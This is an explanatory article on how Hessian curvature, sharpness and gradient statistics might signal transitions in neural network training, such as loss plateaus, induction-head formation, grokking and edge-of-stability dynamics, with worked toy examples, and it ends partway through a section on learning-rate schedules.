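# Hessian curvature and gradient statistics as signs of transitions in neural network training

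## What is a training transition, and which statistics might reveal one?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Improvement is gradual on average, but some changes come quickly. For example, a network that has only memorized its examples may begin to solve new ones, or its error may drop after thousands of steps without progress. A training transition is a comparatively fast change in what the network computes. Such transitions matter for safety testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, points out that an evaluation midway through training gives limited assurance about the final model if a new capability can appear shortly afterwards.

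Statistics that describe the curvature of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) or its gradient (the slope that training follows) might reveal a transition while it happens. Their main advantage is that researchers can compute them without knowing beforehand what the network will learn.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the examples. For a language model, the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, subtracts the result from the parameters, and repeats. Computing the exact gradient over a large dataset takes too long, so each step normally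 uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, also gives each parameter its own step size. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. They often compute statistics from these checkpoints later, in which case they can date an event only to within the gap between two checkpoints.

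The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged, so any pair with ab = 1 is perfect. For an input of 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian has the rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the plane of a and b, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues is the rank.

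| Parameters | Loss | Eigenvalues | Trace | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 4, b = ¼ | 0 | about 16 and 0 | about 16 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | ½ | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient is zero at all three points. Such a point is a local minimum if all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are negative and the rest positive (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*). The origin is a saddle. Gradient descent that starts near it, with a and b both slightly positive, moves slowly at first because the slopes there are tiny, then speeds up as it heads towards ab = 1, so the loss stays nearly flat before dropping steeply. The other two points lie on a curve of solutions with zero loss, which is why each has a zero eigenvalue. They compute the same function, but one is eight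 times as sharp as the other.

Real networks have far larger spectra with a recognizable shape. Sagun and colleagues computed every eigenvalue for a network of about 5,000 parameters and found that most were close to zero, forming the bulk, while a handful of outliers were well separated from it. When they trained small classifiers on data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, confirmed the pattern in full-size image classifiers, including one with 28 million parameters and only 50,000 training examples. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, shows that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and traces it to hidden near-symmetries of the network. An early explanation, that too few examples leave many directions unconstrained,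 therefore cannot fully explain the bulk.

Language models have a variant of this shape. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of a 150-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The spectrum often had about as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a long tail that fell off as a power law. Some eigenvalues were negative, so the model was not at a local minimum of the loss. A few months earlier, in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) had estimated the spectra of models with up to 100 billion parameters.

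Any single number computed from the spectrum leaves out information. For example, the trace at the saddle in the table is zero, although the surface there curves in both directions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that trace and sharpness don't account for flat directions, and that rank counts them but doesn't distinguish a direction in which the loss is exactly constant from one in which it rises as a fourth power. They prefer the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance falls.

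### Gradients of single examples

Because the loss is an average over examples, its gradient is an average too. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i alone, and ḡ for the mean over all n examples. The gradient covariance describes the spread around that mean:

C = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ

Like the Hessian, the gradient covariance C has one row and one column per parameter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each parameter's slope across examples, so its trace is the total variance. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the examples' gradients differ most. Suppose two examples have the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1), with mean (1, 1). The gradients differ only in the first parameter, where they have opposite signs, so the only non-zero entry of the covariance is that parameter's variance, which is 4. The average gradient of a mini-batch of B independently drawn examples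 estimates the mean with an error whose covariance is C/B.

The mean gradient can therefore be near zero either because the network fits every example, so that each gᵢ is small, or because large individual gradients cancel. The loss curve is nearly flat in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the per-example gradients.

### Four known transitions

Small transformers, which share their architecture with current language models, often stay on a loss plateau and then leave it suddenly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. During the plateau, the model correctly copied the first number but got most of the other outputs wrong. At the same time, its attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens feed into a prediction, was gradually shifting towards the right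 positions. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by artificially strengthening attention to those positions and lengthened it by cutting that attention to a half or a fifth, so slow learning of attention is a cause of the delay.

Induction-head formation is the best-documented transition in language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after A B … A it makes B a more likely prediction. Barez and colleagues recount that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts, while the total loss showed only a small bump. In a two-layer model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues found that heads that attend to the previous token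 formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads that depend on them formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The heads had begun to work together even earlier, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The standard example is modular arithmetic, where accuracy on the training sums soon becomes nearly perfect, while accuracy on unseen sums stays near chance for many steps and then climbs steeply. The internal change is much more gradual. A circuit that implements a general solution grows alongside the memorized answers throughout the flat period, and accuracy jumps once that circuit dominates and the memorizing components disappear. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale language-model training, which uses far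 more data and passes over it far fewer times.

The last case is an early slowdown in language-model training that Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call loss deceleration. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve is close to two straight lines with a bend between them. The bend comes at step 5,900 and a loss of 4.05 for a model with 14 million parameters, and at step 4,600 and a loss of 2.64 for one with 7 billion. Of the four cases, this has the weakest claim to being a transition, because it is defined by the loss curve itself. Mircea and colleagues find that improvements on some tokens and deterioration on others begin to cancel out around the bend, but this change in how training proceeds does not by itself show a new computation inside the network.

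### Dating the transition independently

Researchers also use the word "transition" for changes in the statistics themselves. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews many reports of two-phase training, and several of the transitions it lists are changes of this kind, such as sharpness growing and then levelling off, or the top eigenvalue of the gradient covariance rising and then oscillating. If the levelling-off of sharpness counts as the transition, sharpness detects it by definition, and the detection is not evidence about learning. Treating it as evidence could be misleading, because moving along the valley in the two-parameter network from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) multiplies the sharpness by eight without changing the function.

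The transition's date has to come from a separate measurement, such as accuracy on unseen problems or a direct measure of an internal mechanism. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied why language models predict human reading times best early in training and worse afterwards. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how strongly each attention head attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. They dated the transition to the first checkpoint where this score crossed a threshold, then compared that date with the point when the models predicted reading times best. In a further experiment, they suppressed the specialized heads during training, which reduced the later decline in prediction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)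 recommends a similar sequence of identifying the visible event, tracking the hidden variables, modeling them, and testing the model by intervention.

Hoogland and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first dividing training into stages with the local learning coefficient and then searching for matching changes in structure and behaviour. They found significant changes in four of their language model's five stages. The search could have found no matches, so it isn't circular. But it is a weaker check than using a date fixed in advance, because some match is likely when there are many metrics to choose from.

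Behavioural measures can also mislead. A score that counts only exact answers may jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues conclude that this kind of scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in the losses on individual examples. Behaviour and internal structure can also change at different times, as in grokking, so whether a statistic gives early warning depends on which of the two changes it is supposed to precede.

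### Four tests for a signature

A signature is a statistic that changes at a transition and does not change in the same way when there is none. A candidate has to face four questions:

1. Does it coincide with the transition or precede it?
2. Is it absent when no transition occurs?
3. Does it survive a change of learning rate or optimizer?
4. Does it add anything to the loss curve?

Some popular statistics change too late to give early warning of a transition. The overall size of the parameters often falls as a network groks, but according to *ILDR* (2026), a study of grokking detectors, the fall typically comes at or after the transition. Claims of advance warning need particular care because, as Barez and colleagues note, nearly all of them are retrospective. Researchers know when the transition happened and look back through the checkpoints for a statistic that changed before it.

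To show that a statistic gives no signal when there is no transition, researchers need runs without one. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates grokking by test accuracy of at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations, and uses a separate rule to date the rise of its curvature measure. For a related statistic, which describes the path of the parameters, it compares grokking runs with runs that have no weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and with random walks whose steps have the same lengths. Removing weight decay is an imperfect control, since it can alter the curvature whether or not the network groks. Aoyama and Wilcox used a cleaner control, a model without attention layers, which cannot form attention heads. It showed no decline at the point where one- and two-layer models began to deteriorate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics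 for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) gives an explicit alarm threshold with a false-positive rate and a lead time, which most of this work lacks.

The optimizer is the most likely source of false signs of a transition. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it hovers near 2 divided by the learning rate, a limit that does not depend on what the network is learning. With Adam, one can measure either the raw Hessian or one rescaled by Adam's step sizes, and the two can look very different. In the large-batch runs of Meterez and colleagues, the rescaled Hessian had negative eigenvalues much larger in magnitude than its positive ones, probably because of neurons that had almost stopped responding. A real curvature or gradient signature should still appear when the training settings change, but the transition may move to a different step, and the signature should move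 with it. Aoyama and Wilcox found that changing the batch size shifted the formation of specialized heads, and the peak in reading-time predictions shifted with it in three of their four datasets.

How much a statistic can add to the loss curve depends on the transition. The loss clearly shows the end of a plateau, so a statistic is useful there only if it changes earlier or helps explain the delay. A statistic can add more in grokking, because the training loss is already low and test accuracy stays flat until the transition. It can probably add the most in language models, which acquire many skills at different times, because the average loss over all tokens can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. A test for one skill will often detect its arrival with little compute, but someone has to think of the skill first. Curvature and gradient statistics would be most valuable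 for transitions that nobody thought to test for, which are also the hardest to confirm independently.

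## Why would a transition change the curvature or the gradient?

The two-parameter network with the loss L = ½(ab − 1)² goes through a transition simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a and b start equal, positive and close to zero. Gradient descent keeps them equal because the loss has the same slope in each, so the network moves in a straight line from near the saddle at a = b = 0 to the minimum at a = b = 1. At each point on this line, the Hessian has one eigenvector along the line, with curvature 3a² − 1, and one perpendicular to it, with curvature 1 − a². The gradient's norm, or length, is √2·a(1 − a²).

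| a = b | Loss | Gradient norm | Curvature along the path | Curvature across the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.140 | −0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.577 | 0.222 | 0.544 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.707 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The gradient norm rises to a peak of about 0.544 at a = 0.577, where the curvature along the path changes from negative to positive, and then returns to zero. Sharpness, the larger of the two curvatures, falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises to 2.

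The peak and the sign change coincide for a general reason. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared gradient norm changes at the rate −2gᵀHg, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The gradient grows while the loss curves downwards in the direction of travel and shrinks once it curves upwards. A loss that falls faster and faster at the end of a plateau must therefore have negative curvature in the direction of travel, which is the basic reason to look for such transitions in the Hessian.

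The gradient norm adds little here. In gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm, so the norm peaks where the loss curve is steepest. By then, the loss in the example has already fallen by more than half. The negative eigenvalue is more informative, because it is present throughout the plateau and shows that the network is at a saddle, not a minimum. But it doesn't show when the plateau will end. From a = 0.01, the network takes 2.3 units of time to reach a = 0.1, while the eigenvalue barely changes, and another 2.3 units to reach ab = ½. Every tenfold reduction in the starting value lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units, at almost the same curvature.

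### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a stack of layers that only multiply by matrices. It can represent only linear functions, but its parameters multiply one another, so its training has plateaus and sudden drops. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that with two layers and suitably aligned starting weights, training splits into independent copies of the two-parameter example. Each copy learns one mode, a pattern in the input paired with a pattern in the output. The strength s of the mode is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The network's own strength on that mode, w = ab, obeys

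dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

Each mode's strength follows an S-shaped curve over training. It grows from a small value ε to within ε of its target s in a time of about (1/s)·ln(s/ε), in units of one over the learning rate, so the network learns strong modes first.

Consider two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at w = 0.0001. The strong one is half learned at time 1.7 and the weak one at time 4.6, with a plateau between them. If each mode has its own pair of parameters, the Hessian has four eigenvalues:

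| Stage | Loss | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3, 1, −1, −3 |
| Plateau after the strong mode | 0.5 | 6, 1, 0, −1 |
| End | 0 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |

Sharpness doesn't show the second transition, because the weak mode's eigenvalue rises only to 2, which is below the strong mode's 6. The smallest eigenvalue changes at both transitions, from −3 to −1 and then to 0. The negative end of the spectrum may therefore be more useful for detecting transitions in a network that learns many things one after another.

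This calculation assumes convenient starting weights. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied random ones in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They conjectured that a network with very small starting weights passes close to a sequence of saddles, and that the linear map it computes has a higher rank at each saddle than at the one before. They proved this for the step from the first saddle to the second. In one experiment, a four-layer network learning a matrix of rank 3 went through three plateaus. In a wide network, larger random weights instead put the starting point close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, and the loss then falls exponentially without a plateau.

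The curvature signal is weaker in deeper networks. Jacot and colleagues point out that the saddle at the origin has negative Hessian eigenvalues only in two-layer networks. With three layers and the loss ½(abc − 1)², every second derivative at the origin is zero. Along the path a = b = c, the curvature is 5a⁴ − 2a, which is only −0.2 at a = 0.1. It reaches its lowest value, about −0.7, when the loss has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, calls a saddle strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and non-strict if it has none. At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian's eigenvectors don't identify a direction that lowers the loss. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore replace them with "escape directions", which they define for deep networks whose neurons output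 zero for negative inputs.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to convolutional and attention-based networks. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for example by leaving some neurons at zero. If the narrower network has zero gradient, the matching wide network does too, usually at a saddle. Each transition then brings one or a few more units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) into use.

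Zhang and colleagues also find that plateaus can have different causes. In linear networks they come from differences in strength between modes, so making the strengths equal removes every plateau except the one at the start. In a simplified form of attention they come from the random starting values of the heads, because the head that starts largest grows much faster than the others. Making the mode strengths equal shortens these plateaus but doesn't remove them, and adding heads also shortens them. The theory has exceptions. Networks with tanh neurons probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general, and networks with large random starting weights generally don't either.

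### Negative curvature in a transformer

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) measured both ends of the Hessian spectrum in a transformer of about 600,000 parameters as it left a loss plateau. In the task, each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is right. The model quickly learns the possible answers and gives each the same probability, which holds the loss near log K. Much later it begins to use the selector, and the loss drops almost to zero.

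With K = 20, the largest eigenvalue on the plateau was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. At the transition, the largest jumped to between 30 and 80 in the settings tested. After training converged, the smallest was slightly positive, at about 0.0001. The eigenvalues had the signs expected of a network leaving a saddle and arriving at a minimum, and these signs stayed the same when Sahasrabudhe varied the number of examples and iterations used to estimate them.

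The sizes fit the simple theory less well. The negative curvature was about 560 times weaker than the positive curvature, whereas the two are equal at the saddle of the two-parameter network. It was also too weak to directly determine how long the plateau lasted. Under plain gradient descent at the same learning rate of 0.001, a displacement along that direction would need about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, but the model left the plateau within several thousand. The model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales every parameter's step, so the raw eigenvalue predicts timing poorly. The jump in sharpness to 30–80 also has no counterpart in the two-parameter network, where sharpness dips and then settles at twice its starting value.

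Sahasrabudhe dated the internal change separately by shuffling the selectors between examples and checking whether the loss rose. The loss on shuffled examples began to rise about halfway through the plateau on average, so the model was already using the selector well before the ordinary loss fell. The smallest eigenvalue was negative on the plateau both before and after that point, so its sign doesn't show when the change happened. Most of these results come from a single random seed, and in the settings with three seeds, the standard deviation of the plateau's length was 22% to 71% of its mean.

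### Induction heads as a three-parameter problem

The formation of an induction head can also be reduced to a few multiplying parameters. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gave a simplified two-layer transformer a list of N items, each followed by its label, and then asked for the label of one of the items. They proved that if all weights start at zero, the data have no preferred direction and each step uses the exact average gradient, training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. In their experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions grew large:

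- α makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- β makes the final query attend to the label whose item matches it.
- γ copies the label found in this way to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so its formation didn't depend on changes in the other 16. They then proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that γ always passes ½ first, followed by β and then α. The time γ needs grows in proportion to N, while the times for β and α grow with N².

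Growth in each parameter steepens the loss gradient for the next. Before training, attention averages everything in the context. That average contains a little of the right label, so copying it to the output reduces the loss slightly, and γ grows. Once γ has grown, increasing β also reduces the loss by directing attention to the right label, but the slope in β is only of order 1/N² because the untrained first layer provides a very weak signal. Once β has grown, the slope in α is steep and α rises quickly.

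β's gradient is small but never zero, so the slow phase here is a gentle slope rather than an exact saddle. The curvature argument still applies. If the gradient norm grows as β and α reinforce each other, the loss must curve downwards along the path, as it does when a and b grow together. The same is less certain to hold in a language model, because the order of events can differ. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the previous-token heads, which play α's role, formed first. Attending to the previous token probably helps on ordinary text for other reasons, such as predicting common phrases.

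### Noise, overlap and equivalent minima

Real training uses mini-batches, whose random errors could hide or shift these signatures. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise usually slows the learning of modes but doesn't change their order. If the labels contain no random errors, the random movement along a mode is itself a signature. It peaks when the mode is half learned in a two-layer network, or 60% learned in a four-layer one, and vanishes once the mode is fully learned. In the two-layer case, the mode also grows fastest when half learned, so the peak accompanies the transition and gives no early warning. Calculating the random movement also requires knowing the modes in advance.

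Noise had a larger effect on timing in Sahasrabudhe's transformer. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, although without noise larger steps should shorten it. Sahasrabudhe suggests that the noise acts mainly along directions of high curvature and so keeps the model from aligning with the shallow direction that leads off the plateau. Nobody has tested this by comparing the gradient covariance with the Hessian's eigenvectors on the plateau.

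A more basic problem is that transitions can overlap. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analysed networks in which the number of modes grows in proportion to the input size. The separate drops in loss then merge into one continuous decline. By time c·ln(1/ρ), where ρ measures the size of the starting weights, the network has learned the modes stronger than 1/(2c), as far as its width allows. Every mode still goes through its own transition, but the loss and the sharpness may show no step.

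Martin and colleagues also describe an earlier phase, called "silent alignment", in which the network's internal directions turn towards those of the data while the loss stays at its initial value. The Hessian would change little during this phase because the weights are still tiny, so the Hessian's eigenvalues must stay close to their values at the origin.

Finally, equivalent minima can differ in sharpness, and the starting point determines which one the network reaches, because gradient flow never changes a² − b². A network that starts at about a = 1.94, b = 0 ends at a = 2, b = 0.5, which is more than twice as sharp as a = b = 1. Its sharpness falls from 4 to about 3.8, then rises to 4.25. Its output changes just as much as on the path from the saddle, where sharpness halves and then quadruples. Its loss has no plateau, because the gradient is large from the start. Deep linear networks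 have even more equivalent minima because, as Corlouer and colleagues note, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers doesn't change the loss.

Unlike sharpness, the number of negative eigenvalues can be compared between equivalent networks. Rescaling a and b in opposite directions, or inserting such a pair of matrices, changes the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero. Rescaling the Hessian by Adam's step sizes also leaves these counts unchanged. However, eigenvalues as close to zero as −0.005 are easy to miscount.

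## How does sharpness move when the optimizer alone drives it?

Gradient flow can follow a valley of any sharpness, but gradient descent overshoots when the valley is too sharp for its step size. The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a solution the network can settle in. Because of this limit, sharpness can rise, level off and oscillate whether or not the network is going through a transition.

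### The stability limit

Take a one-dimensional loss ½cx², which has curvature c everywhere and its minimum at x = 0. The slope at x is cx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to

x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

With learning rate η and curvature c, each step multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηc. If c is below 1/η, this factor is between 0 and 1, and x shrinks steadily. If c is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between 0 and −1, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, but the jumps shrink. If c is above 2/η, the jumps grow without limit. For example, a curvature of 20 gives a factor of −0.8 at a learning rate of 0.09 and −1.2 at 0.11.

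With many parameters and a constant Hessian, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector, so gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit to (2 + 2m)/η. Adam has a similar limit, but on the preconditioned sharpness.

The Hessian of a neural network changes as the parameters move, so training can cross the limit without diverging. In the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², for example, gradient flow never changes a² − b², but a step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Large errors therefore bring a and b closer together in size, which makes the valley less sharp.

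Suppose this network starts at a = 4, b = 0.26 with a learning rate of 0.15. Its sharpness is about 16, above the limit of 13.3. The error ab − 1 changes sign at every step and at first grows by about 40% each time. The loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 2.5 after 13 steps. By then a² − b² has fallen so far that the oscillation starts to die out, and the network settles near a = 3.1, b = 0.32, with a sharpness of 9.7. It computes almost the same function as it did at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have settled close to where it began, with no spike in the loss and almost no change in sharpness.

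### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step. They trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with squared error and once with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

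Cohen and colleagues called the rise of sharpness towards 2/η "progressive sharpening", and they called the regime where it hovers at or just above that value the "edge of stability". In this regime, the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. A deep linear network and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text behaved the same way.

The limit can prevent most of the sharpening that would occur under gradient flow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below its limit throughout this path, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The limit at that rate is 12.5, so sharpness could only about double before reaching it, whereas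 it rose about 350-fold under gradient flow.

The point at which sharpness levels off also depends on the learning rate. In many of the networks, runs with different learning rates followed the same path at first, and their sharpness curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate. Each run left this path when its sharpness reached the limit for its learning rate. Runs with larger learning rates left earlier, when the network had learned less, so the levelling-off doesn't mark any particular stage of learning. The transformer and the deep linear network didn't follow a shared path so closely, although their sharpness also levelled off near 2/η.

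Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain why it happens. With cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models, sharpness usually falls late in training because the second derivative of the loss becomes small once the network is confident in its answers. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, saw this in a convolutional network with a stability limit of 200, where sharpness peaked at around 85 to 105 near step 4,000 and fell to between 14 and 18 by step 15,000. A peak in sharpness can therefore come from growing confidence, even in a run that never reaches the edge of stability.

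### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why sharpness hovers at the limit. Let x be the network's displacement along the top eigenvector, and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the limit, one step changes them approximately as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which following the gradient raises sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of sharpness itself. The two equations produce a repeating cycle:

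1. While x is tiny, sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once sharpness passes the limit, y is positive, and x grows exponentially while changing sign at every step.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the second equation changes direction and sharpness starts to fall.
4. When sharpness drops below the limit, x shrinks again and the cycle restarts.

The term βx²/2 comes from the third derivative of the loss. Two successive steps land on opposite sides of the valley, so their slopes along the top eigenvector nearly cancel when averaged. The rest of the average gradient is the gradient at the centre plus x²/2 times the gradient of sharpness. Descending along that average therefore moves the network towards flatter parts of the valley, and this effect grows with the square of the oscillation's amplitude. In the two-parameter network, it shrinks a² − b².

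When sharpness crosses the limit, the effect on the loss is delayed. In one of Cohen and colleagues' runs, the loss kept falling smoothly for around 215 steps after the crossing, then spiked once the oscillation had grown large enough. The crossing predicts the spike, but the optimizer causes it, so someone looking for early warnings of a transition could easily misread the crossing as one.

Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, traced a similar four-phase cycle to the size of the network's last layer. In their account, the oscillation grows until the errors are larger than the target values. The outputs then overshoot so badly that gradient descent shrinks the last layer, and sharpness falls with it. In the networks they tested, the norm of that layer and the sharpness moved in the same direction most of the time. The norm takes much less computation than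 sharpness, but because the two are linked, it can't independently confirm a change in sharpness.

Damian and colleagues assumed that sharpening continues at the edge and that only one eigenvalue is unstable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, objected that such assumptions are hard to verify. They instead proved that sharpness rises past the limit and falls back in a specific three-parameter network with output u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), where the input x₁ varies a lot but is unrelated to the answer, and x₂ varies little and fully determines it.

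In this network, the oscillation is almost entirely in v₁, the weight on the irrelevant input. The weight on the relevant input, v₂, rises at every step of training, so the useful part of the network keeps improving while the loss spikes and the sharpness swings. Liu and colleagues had to restrict the size of v₁ to keep the dynamics regular, and real networks don't separate so neatly into an oscillating part and a steadily improving one. They chose the example because earlier work had found that large but uninformative features, such as background colour, drive the oscillations in image classifiers too.

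### Training on mini-batches

With mini-batches, full-batch sharpness often settles below 2/η, or doesn't settle at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity takes its place at the limit. For a mini-batch B with gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, they defined batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where E is the average over random mini-batches. This is the typical curvature of a batch's own loss along the step that the batch produces. In three kinds of image classifier, trained on 8,000 images, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and the level was lower for smaller batches.

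The loss curve alone isn't enough to tell whether SGD has reached this edge. In *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, Beneventano (2026) points out that the loss of SGD oscillates throughout training. Some of this oscillation is sampling noise, which occurs even in flat regions. To distinguish noise from the effect of excessive curvature, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate partway through training. If noise causes the oscillation, it grows somewhat and settles again. If excessive curvature causes it, the loss spikes and the network moves to a different region of the loss landscape. In their runs, this move occurred only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

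Liao and colleagues offered an explanation for the lower full-batch sharpness by adding noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. For sharpness to stay constant on average, the average of x² must equal 2α/β. Mini-batch noise adds η²σ² to x² at each step, where σ² is the variance of the gradient along the top eigenvector. The oscillation must shrink slightly at each step to make up for this, which requires sharpness to be below the limit:

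average sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Because σ² is proportional to one over the batch size, the gap should be too, if α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues tested this with squared-error loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a learning rate of 0.01 and therefore a limit of 200:

| Network | Batch size | Final full-batch sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 |
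| Fully connected | 5,000 (all) | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | 50 | about 131 |
| Convolutional | 5,000 (all) | about 202 |

In the fully connected network, the gap between SGD and full-batch training shrank with batch size as a power law with exponent −1.27, compared with −1 in the theory. The formula is less reliable for the size of the gap, because α was often negative when Liao and colleagues measured it at the oscillating parameters. Batch sharpness also wasn't exactly at the limit in their runs. It was about 183 at a batch size of 100, though they averaged it slightly differently.

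Two results from Andreyev and Beneventano fit the formula poorly. They found no power law relating the gap to batch size across their networks, although they measured the gap from 2/η, whereas Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch result. They also added artificial noise to full-batch gradient descent, and sharpness settled below 2/η only when the noise came from reweighting the examples. They concluded that differences between the batches' Hessians, which the formula leaves out, are essential. The experiment isn't decisive, because noise that is equal in all directions, or that matches each parameter's variance separately, can have the wrong variance along the top eigenvector. Under both accounts, a change in batch size alone can move full-batch sharpness, which matters for detecting transitions.

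### The learning-rate schedule

Most large training runs change the learning rate on a schedule, typically raising it at the start and lowering it later, and each change moves the sharpness limit. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness reached the limit, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped when it reached the new limit.

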